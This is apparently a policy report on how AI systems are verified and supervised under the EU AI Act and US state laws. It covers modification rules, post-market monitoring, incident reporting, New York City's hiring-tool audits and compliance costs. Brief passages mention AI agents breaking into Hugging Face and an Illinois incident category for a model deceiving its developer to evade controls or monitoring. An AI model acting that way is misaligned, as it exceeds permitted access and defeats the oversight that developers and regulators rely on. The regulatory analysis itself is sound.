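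A national authority that suspects the developer of a violation must send the AI Office a reasoned request rather than take over the case itself. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. A faulty agent could keep rejecting job applicants in the meantime, but the national authority could still investigate employers that use it.

### Access for equality bodies

Article 77 gives access to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as those that handle discrimination complaints. These bodies could greatly help people who don't know that a model has treated them unfairly, because a single complaint might lead them to discover a pattern affecting hundreds.

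The original Act let these bodies request documents directly from companies. Under the amendment, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide the documents without undue delay and obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating the bank could ask the financial supervisor for the bank's impact assessment and the vendor's error rates. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, it can ask the supervisor to organise a test of the model.

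Going through the supervisor helps an equality body with no engineers, since the supervisor should know which documents exist and how to test a model. But the body's investigation can now stall if the supervisor is busy, because the supervisor must act without "undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. The amendment leaves intact any power the body has under other laws to ask companies directly, so its effect will differ between countries.

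The rules are less clear for systems the AI Office supervises. Information it collects with its new powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. An equality body could argue that Article 77 is part of the Act and exists to help enforce other rights, but a company would have grounds to object if the body used the information in a discrimination case.

### Whether regulators have enough staff

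Colorado's budget for its new law is small. In *SB 26-189*, a cost estimate written for the legislature the week before the governor signed the law, Armstrong and Vivek (2026) allow for one lawyer to spend about two days a week (0.4 of a post) writing the rules in the 2026–27 budget year, and nothing after that. The attorney general's office would then handle AI complaints with its existing staff and rank them against every other complaint about deceptive business practices. Armstrong and Vivek expect few court cases, partly because they assume that companies will obey the law.

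Illinois has a better arrangement because large frontier developers pay for their own supervision. The state agency estimates its yearly costs and charges each developer a share. If the costs were $1 million and ten developers split them equally, each would pay $100,000, less than 0.02% of its revenue. The agency could hire specialists without competing with schools and roads for money. But the agency specializes in emergency management, so it will have to find people who can tell a serious risk assessment from an evasive one.

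In the EU, the amendment entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum. The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, and many of them worked on general-purpose models or on promoting European AI. The AI Office can recover the costs of its work on companies that broke the law, but not the costs of examining companies that turn out to have complied, and it can't know in advance which companies those will be.

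National authorities will do most of the regulatory work on AI in credit and hiring, and some countries were late even in naming them. If an expert needs three weeks to examine one technical file properly, including a test of the system, a team of five could get through about 75 files a year. A country with such a team and several hundred high-risk systems on its market would take years to examine each one once, and by then the vendor of a credit model would probably have retrained it several times.

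## Changes, incidents and repeat checks after deployment

When the vendor declares that its credit model wrongly refuses 2% of recent immigrants, the figure describes one version of the model and one set of test files. It can become wrong for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with the vendor:

- **Drifting data.** Wages and prices rise, so an income that used to indicate a safe borrower no longer does.
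- **New users.** A second bank buys the model and lends mainly to seasonal workers, who hardly appeared in the tests.
- **Retraining.** The vendor updates the model on recent loans, which improves its overall accuracy but makes it worse for immigrants.
- **A changed component.** Another company replaces a language model on which the vendor's product depends.

Several changes can happen at once. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it is a different system that needs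 a full reassessment.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the AI Act, the provider must do a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the new assessment is required even if only the current deployer will use the modified system.

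It is unclear when a change "affects" compliance. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Read literally, this could include a change that only makes the model fairer. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, the test is instead whether a change creates a different hazard or raises the level of risk. The guide also lets a manufacturer keep the old tests for anything the change didn't affect.

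The Blue Guide's approach seems better, because a vendor that has to repeat its assessment after correcting a bias has a reason not to correct it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, recommends that the AI Office publish criteria and examples of changes that do and do not count. The paper comes from a think tank series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from clear rules. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on the question.

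Under internal control, the vendor decides whether a change is substantial and, if it is, carries out the new assessment itself. The maker of the stadium cameras must instead tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the cameras need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in its original technical file, along with how it will keep the system compliant. The Act states this explicitly for systems that keep learning after release. A provider that retrains a model by hand can also avoid a new assessment, because the definition of substantial modification excludes any change the provider planned in the initial assessment.

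The United States has a more developed version of this idea for medical AI. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device. The FDA's guidance recommends three parts:

1. a description of each planned modification
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, including the results it must achieve
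3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the protocol controls those risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission. The maker of tumour-detection software might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release an update only if the software still finds at least 92% of tumours. Extending the software to a different disease would fall outside the plan.

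The main difference is who approves the plan. The FDA can reject a vague plan before the device reaches patients, and an EU notified body can object to one in a medical device's file. Nobody outside the vendor reviews the plan for a credit model before release. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A vendor could write that it will retrain on "any suitable data", and an authority could dispute only after release whether this counts as a plan.

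### Retraining the credit model every quarter

A good plan for the credit model would be much narrower. The vendor might commit to using the latest 24 months of loans, the same kinds of data and the same type of model. It would release a new version only if that version wrongly refused at most 20 of 1,000 recent immigrants in a fresh test. Retraining within those limits should not count as a substantial modification.

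The plan should limit how many times the vendor may retry the test, or make the test harder after each failure. A version with a true error rate of 2.5% has about an 18% chance of passing this test by luck. If the vendor produced four such versions and tested each on new files, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 55%.

What the vendor compares each version with also matters. If the plan allowed the error rate to rise by 0.2 percentage points from one version to the next, eight retrainings in two years could raise it from 2% to 3.6%. The bank would then wrongly refuse 288 immigrants a year instead of 160, although no single update looked serious. Comparing every version with the original assessment prevents this.

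Other changes would probably fall outside the plan. Selling the model to employers for screening job applicants would move it from one listed use to another, and Schnurr thinks regulators can assume that such a change is substantial. It is less clear whether extending the model from personal loans to mortgages would be substantial, because both belong to the same listed use.

The bank can also alter the outcome without changing the model, for instance by raising its cut-off from 600 to 650. Schnurr raises the same problem with a hiring tool whose user adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings. The bank's change counts as planned if the vendor assessed every cut-off from 550 to 700, but if the vendor assessed only 600, the bank may have substantially modified the system and become its provider. The vendor can spare its customers this risk by testing a range of cut-offs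 and stating that range in the instructions.

### When a supplier replaces the language model

The payslip reader that the vendor sells with its credit model might run on another company's language model. The vendor tested the reader on 30,000 payslips without a serious error, which puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Then that company announces that it will switch off the model in 60 days and offer a newer one.

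The newer model may well be better, but the 30,000 successes came from the old one, so the vendor has to run the trials again to make the same claim. On Schnurr's reading, whether the vendor also needs a new conformity assessment depends on whether the initial one anticipated such an update. The vendor couldn't have described the performance of a model that didn't exist yet, but it could have specified the tests that any replacement must pass. Specifying those tests ought to count as anticipating the update, but merely warning that the language model "may change" ought not to.

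The vendor also needs the supplier's help. The AI Act already requires the two to have a written agreement on information and technical access, and the European Union's 2026 amendment makes breaches of that duty subject to fines. A sensible agreement would guarantee several months' notice and access to the old model until the tests are complete. To catch unannounced changes, the vendor could run the same 200 payslips through the reader every morning and compare the answers.

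Updating one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. In Schnurr's example, one hospital system estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and its estimates become more accurate for the elderly. But the alarm system was designed around the old estimates, so it may now perform worse. Patients could therefore be less safe even though neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification.

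### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life and to check that it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

Much of the data has to come from deployers. The bank must monitor the model according to the instructions, tell the vendor about relevant problems, and suspend use if it has reason to think the model poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

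For credit, the most important data arrives late, since a borrower may take a year or two to default. The bank can see other signals sooner, such as approval rates. About 2,000 recent immigrants apply each quarter and 45% of them are approved, so a fall in that rate of just over three percentage points from one quarter to the next would be more than chance usually produces. It would be a good reason to have loan officers review a sample of refusals, though it wouldn't prove that the model had become less accurate.

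The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for credit and hiring begin. A vendor that waits for the template will have little time to build the data connections with its customers. Authorities will also find it harder to compare plans that follow different formats.

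### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as creating an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

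A provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Bluenote Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives the general limit of 15 days after becoming aware, and a shorter one of two days. Illinois's general limit for frontier models is much shorter, at 72 hours:

| Law | Event | Latest time to report |
|---|---|---|
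| EU | Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU | A death | 10 days |
| EU | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Illinois | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

An EU provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. An authority that receives a report has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. Providers that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead, and it passes the information to the national authority.

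These deadlines suit a crash or a power cut better than a biased credit model. If wrong refusals rise from 2% to 5%, nobody can say which day the rise became an incident. It counts as one only if it breaches a law such as the EU's equality rules, and a court might take years to decide whether it does. A vendor that wanted to delay reporting could argue that it had found a statistical difference but no breach. But if the model caused the same unlawful discrimination in at least three countries, that could count as a widespread infringement, and the deadline would fall to two days.

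Banks that build their own credit models already report major computer failures under another EU law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they need to file an extra report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals.

The Illinois General Assembly defined a critical safety incident as any of the following:

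- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

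The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Members of the public can also report incidents, and from 2029 the state agency will publish anonymised totals every year.

Most of the definition requires harm to have already happened. If thieves stole a model's parameters but hadn't yet hurt anyone, the theft would not be reportable, although a warning would be most useful then. The exception is the deception category, which is also the only one that might have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had the law been in force. The break-in would have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

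Illinois handles model updates more loosely than the EU. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

### Systems already on the market

Many systems will be exempt from all of these EU duties at first, because under Article 111(2) the duties apply to a high-risk system released before the start date only once its design changes significantly.

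If the vendor lawfully sold its credit model to one bank on 1 December 2027, the day before the duties for credit begin, it could sell the same model to 40 more banks in later years. If each were as large as the first, the exempt model would score more than four million applications a year. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers, so those banks would seem to need no fundamental rights impact assessment for the model. The Act also would not require the vendor to monitor the model or report incidents. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

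There is a reasonable case for some grace period. Without one, banks might have to switch off working models on a single day, and vendors would have to reconstruct records of decisions they made years earlier. But exempting private companies indefinitely goes well beyond what is needed to avoid these problems.

It also creates a difficulty for models that need retraining. The original Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. Whether a change counts as one depends partly on what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, which an exempt model never had. The vendor could argue that fresh data leaves the design unchanged, while an authority could reply that the choice of training data is part of the design. Until someone settles this, even routine retraining could end the exemption.

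The exemption covers only units of the same "type and model", which raises a similar question about customised versions. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone systems on the market at the same time count as the same one. If the vendor adjusts its model for each bank, it isn't clear whether the 41st version is an old product or a new one.

### Agents and the idea of a fixed product

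All of these rules compare a system with an earlier version of itself. Nannini and colleagues argue that this approach works badly for AI agents, because an agent's behaviour can shift gradually without anyone releasing an update. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

For example, a hiring agent is behaving as planned if it chooses between a calendar and an email tool that its provider has listed and tested. If it retrains itself on recruiters' feedback and the provider didn't assess this, the change may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is an agent that builds up memories over months and gradually begins to favour candidates who resemble earlier hires, because its software stays the same and the change can't be traced to a particular day.

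Schnurr describes a further problem with general-purpose agents. They usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare them with. An agent may also start doing high-risk work on its own, but the rules on changes of purpose are written for cases where a person or company decides to use it that way.

The rules are still useful for agents because the Act also regulates the provider's continuing work, including risk management and monitoring. It can also keep an agent off the market if nobody can track its behaviour, which may be the right result for hiring. The argument is still mostly theoretical, since no high-risk agent has yet had to comply.

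Nannini and colleagues propose continuous monitoring. The provider would regularly save the agent's memory, list of tools and operating rules, and compare its behaviour with the original assessment. If a measure crossed a set limit, the provider would have to reassess the agent. The provider of the hiring agent, for example, could submit the same 500 invented CVs every week and check whether the shortlist had changed. Monitoring would catch changes that someone thought to measure, but it could miss an agent that behaves differently with real candidates.

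Ferrario suggests a stricter comparison, in which a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, the requirements it must meet and its overall level of trustworthiness. This makes people state in advance what must not change. However, using an overall level lets gains on one requirement offset losses on another, which Article 9 does not allow, so separate limits for each requirement would be safer.

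Monitoring also depends on records that the provider can't rewrite without detection. In a tamper-evident log, software computes a short fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint before it. The provider regularly gives an outsider the latest fingerprint. If anyone later alters an old entry, every fingerprint after it changes, so the log no longer matches the outsider's copy.

Such a log can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a project that monitored public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of their content. A fingerprint of part of a document is valid, but it can't be used to verify the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation was complete, which cases it covers and what it leaves out.

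Another option is to let checks expire. A notified body's certificate for a listed use can last four years, in which time a provider that retrains every quarter would release 16 new versions. The vendor's own declaration for the credit model has no expiry date. With a fixed limit of, say, one year, nobody would have to prove a change was substantial before asking for a new check. This would cost more for systems that hardly change, and a year is still a long time for an agent that changes weekly. A better rule might have checks expire after a year or as soon as monitoring shows that the system has crossed one of its original limits, whichever comes first.

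## Results and costs of verification rules so far

The AI Act's duties for credit and hiring systems start in December 2027, so their effects can't be measured yet. The closest evidence comes from older rules for hiring tools in New York City and for medical devices and large online platforms in the EU.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants or decide promotions must have an independent auditor check the tools every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tools. The auditor calculates the rate at which each tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each rate by the highest one.

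Local Law 144 sets no minimum for this ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

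Most companies in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if an employer bases its decision 40% on the software's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on work samples, but not if it bases the decision 40% on the score and 60% on an interview.

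Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it and need not tell anyone what it decided. When an audit is missing, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no tool to audit, or considers its tool exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

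The law changed some employers' behaviour. One company in the survey used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. It isn't clear that this helped applicants, because the law doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiters who make the decisions instead.

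Employers may also have published mainly the audits that made them look good. Of 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the usual warning level in US employment practice. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market fell below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post the results. One employer in New York had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

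An employer could have a rational motive for hiding a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost far more.

### What the published audits were worth

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, published in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

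Readers could often learn little about an employer from the audit it posted. The law lets employers pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, and JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to have published results from the same analyses. An employer with an unusually high pass mark could therefore post reassuring figures that come mostly from companies with lower pass marks.

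About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data on real applicants. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores usually produce similar results for every group, no matter how biased the tool is, because the tool didn't generate them.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

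*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the missing applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, while the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%, and 50% of the most selected group. The reported ratio is 0.9. If another 100 applicants have no recorded race, the true rate for Black applicants could be from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.6 to 1.27. The audit would not rule out a serious disparity.

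Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. The second assumption seems more realistic, but applicants who decline to state their race may differ from those who answer.

### How New York enforced the law

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

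The department depended mainly on complaints and received only two in the period (Hoodline, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

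The department also lacked expertise. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not a specialist in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also said there had been few complaints. The department later told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the low number of complaints is weak support for that, because applicants can't complain about a tool that no one has told them the employer uses.

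Employers' discretion explains why so few audits appeared and why the city couldn't simply list the companies that should have posted one. But the department also missed 16 of the 17 potential problems at companies that had already posted their audits, which employers' discretion doesn't explain. The department had a formal case-review workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither for these reviews.

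Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells Local Law 144 audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, the changes most likely to uncover employers that never posted anything.

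Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. A bill before the city council would create an office with an online complaint portal. But more inspectors will help only if they can find out which employers use the tools.

The AI Act closes New York's main loophole. A bank can't take a credit model out of the high-risk category by giving its score less weight, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. A provider that claims an exemption must also register the system, so authorities at least know it exists. Colorado's law is closer to New York's, since it covers only tools that materially influence a decision, and the company is the first to judge whether a tool does. Colorado could reduce the problem by requiring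 companies to record why they consider a tool exempt.

New York's law provides little evidence on whether the AI Act's requirements will make systems fairer. It never required employers to fix anything, and it applied to employers, who usually lease the software and can't examine or retrain it.

### The breast-implant fraud

The EU has used notified bodies for decades. Their worst known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud at the factory in March 2010, after more than 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

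TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP could therefore hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived and show them quality-system documents that looked fine.

Purchase records could have exposed the fraud. If each implant needs 300 grams of gel, a factory that sells 100,000 implants a year needs 30 tonnes of approved gel. An auditor who found invoices for only five tonnes would know something was wrong without opening any implants.

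The Court of Justice held that EU law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

EU legislators responded with a stricter regulation in 2017. Notified bodies must now audit makers of riskier devices every year, and at least once every five years they must visit unannounced and test a sample of devices. Authorities also examine notified bodies much more closely before designating them.

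### The shortage that followed

The stricter regulation made notified bodies scarce. When it began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Each also had to do more work per device.

By October 2022, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications for new certificates and notified bodies had issued about 2,000. The notified bodies expected that total to reach only about 7,000 by May 2024, when the transition period was due to end. Roughly 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by then. Hospitals could have lost access to devices that worked well, so legislators extended the deadlines in 2023.

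It is hard to tell whether the stricter checks have made devices safer. The extensions kept many products on the market under their old certificates, and manufacturers dropped others, so comparing injuries before and after 2021 wouldn't isolate the effect of the checks.

For AI, the PIP case is mainly a warning about quality-management certificates. A vendor that follows EN 18286 may have excellent procedures for approving a new credit model and still run a different version at the bank. Such a substitution is easier to detect in software than in silicone. If the bank holds the model's files, a checker can compare their digital fingerprint with that of the tested version in seconds. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the bank sees only the scores, and a checker would need access to those servers, preferably unannounced.

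The shortage of notified bodies could recur for biometric systems and medical AI. It is also a good reason to count the bodies able to do outside checks of AI for credit and hiring before setting a date for requiring those checks.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these services must assess the "systemic" risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take measures against them. They must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, and publish the risk assessment and the audit report.

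The first 19 services had to complete their assessments by late August 2023, but the public could not read most of them until the first audit reports came out in November 2024. By then the assessments were more than a year old, and some platforms had changed their features and rules.

The auditors, mostly large accounting and consulting firms, judged compliance with each duty separately and then gave an overall opinion. Under the Commission's rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Several large platforms received a negative overall opinion although their auditors found that they met most of their duties. A platform that failed one duty out of 50 would get the same overall opinion as one that failed 30, so readers have to look at the individual conclusions.

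The reports were less useful on the hardest questions. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors could check fairly easily that a platform had a risk-assessment process and had followed it, but judging whether the platform had correctly estimated its recommendation algorithm's effect on teenagers would have required much more data and a method that experts agree on.

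Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned in 2024 that traditional audit firms could reduce ambitious ideas about testing algorithms to standard checklists completed under tight deadlines. In March 2025, civil society groups coordinated by CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, reviewed the platforms' first risk assessments. They criticised the platforms for writing too little about risks from their own design, giving little data on whether their measures worked, and rarely showing how they had consulted the people affected.

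Outsiders also struggle to check the platforms' figures. Burnat and Davidson cite their own earlier work on X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, which found that limits on automated data access blocked independent verification. Without that data, researchers can criticise how a platform describes a risk but can't easily measure the risk.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The reasons were the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising database and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Audits did not prompt the fine, since the Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out. An audit can still help a regulator decide where to look next, but this case shows that regulators also need to investigate for themselves.

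The clearest benefit so far has come from publishing the platforms' risk assessments, because outsiders could criticise them only after reading them. This supports Illinois's decision to make frontier developers publish their audit reports, even in redacted form. Systemic risk is also hard to measure for frontier models, but this problem is much smaller for credit scoring, where a checker can count wrong refusals. The platforms are a few dozen very large services that can easily afford an audit, so their experience is little guide to what a vendor with 20 employees could manage.

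### What the rules cost per system

Most estimates of the AI Act's costs are based on one 2021 study, which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the Commission. They estimated that a provider that had not already done any of the required work would spend about €29,000 to meet the Act's requirements for an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17% extra. Setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost another €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

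The Commission's proposal from the same year used much lower figures:

| Cost | Estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system | €6,000–7,000 | Provider |
| Verification | €3,000–7,500 | Provider |
| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | Deployer |

Much of the gap seems to arise because the proposal counted human oversight as a cost to the deployer and allowed for the testing and record-keeping that a careful company already does. Its headline figures also exclude the cost of a new quality management system.

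The credit vendor's extra cost could therefore be close to the Commission's figure of €9,000 to €14,500 if it already documents its data and has a certified quality system. If it has neither, it could pay about €290,000 in the first year, roughly 20 to 30 times as much.

The highest well-known estimate came from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules. In 2021 it estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years, and that a small business deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. The €400,000 is roughly the upper estimate for setting up a new quality system and maintaining it for a year.

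CEPS researchers replied that the think tank had misused their study. The 17% figure applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies with no compliance measures in place. This objection is strong against the €31 billion total but weaker against the €400,000 figure, which a young company without any quality system could face, though mostly as a one-time cost.

CEPS and its partners estimated the total cost at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion by 2025, assuming that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute could clearly classify 18% of the systems in its sample as high-risk. If that were the true share, the total would be €2.9 billion to €5.9 billion. The sample was not representative, but the calculation shows how much the total depends on the classification rules.

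A cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system also circulates. Its primary source is unclear, and it doesn't match the three items in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which add up to €14,000 to €22,500. A company can't use the estimate to plan a budget without knowing which costs it includes.

Newer official figures give little information about the cost per system. In November 2025, the Commission estimated that its plans to simplify digital rules would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but those plans also covered data, privacy and cybersecurity rules. According to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment, delays in establishing standards and national authorities have made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The 2021 estimates rest on the assumption that providers would know what they had to do, so they are probably too low for a vendor that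 has to pay lawyers to work it out.

None of these estimates measures what companies have spent complying with the high-risk rules. The first reliable figures will probably come after 2027, and even then it will be hard to separate the cost of the law from the cost of testing that vendors would have done anyway.

The provider pays most of the cost of complying at first, but it can raise its prices, and the bank can pass the increase on to borrowers. If complying costs €290,000 and the provider recovers it in one year from a single bank with 100,000 applications, the cost is €2.90 per application. If the provider recovers it from 20 such banks, the cost is less than 15 cents per application.

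### Do fixed costs favour large companies?

Most of these costs don't grow in proportion to a company's sales, so they are harder on small firms. For example, a quality management system that costs €260,000 would take 13% of the sales of a vendor with one product and €2 million in sales. A vendor with 20 products and €200 million in sales could spend twice as much, and that would be only 0.26% of its sales.

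Some evidence suggests that digital rules can increase market concentration. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which outside technology suppliers websites used before and after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%.

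Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may also have dropped small suppliers for fear of being liable for them, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of fixed costs. A bank with the same fear might buy its credit model from the best-known vendor.

The 2026 amendment offers smaller companies shorter documentation, simpler quality management and lower maximum fines. According to its preamble, it extends relief to small mid-caps partly because growing companies would otherwise suddenly face the rules for large ones. Companies will still face that change when they grow past the new threshold of 750 employees.

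The relief for small vendors mainly reduces the cost of paperwork. A small vendor still needs about 30,000 payslips to show that its payslip reader fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the same as a large one. It may also find them harder to get because it has fewer customers. Cutting that requirement for small vendors would be hard to justify, because a wrong refusal does the same harm whoever made the model.

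Regulatory sandboxes could help more with testing. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system for a limited time while an authority supervises the work and advises the company on how to comply. The AI Act gives small companies and start-ups in the EU priority access. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) notes that similar schemes for financial technology have helped some firms reach the market faster, and that their introduction is associated with more venture investment.

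But Ahern doubts that AI companies will find the EU's sandboxes attractive. Unlike following a harmonised standard, taking part doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity. Companies may also worry about showing confidential information to an authority. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and directly help only the companies admitted, so a country with hundreds of small vendors would help most of them more by publishing clear guidance and test methods.

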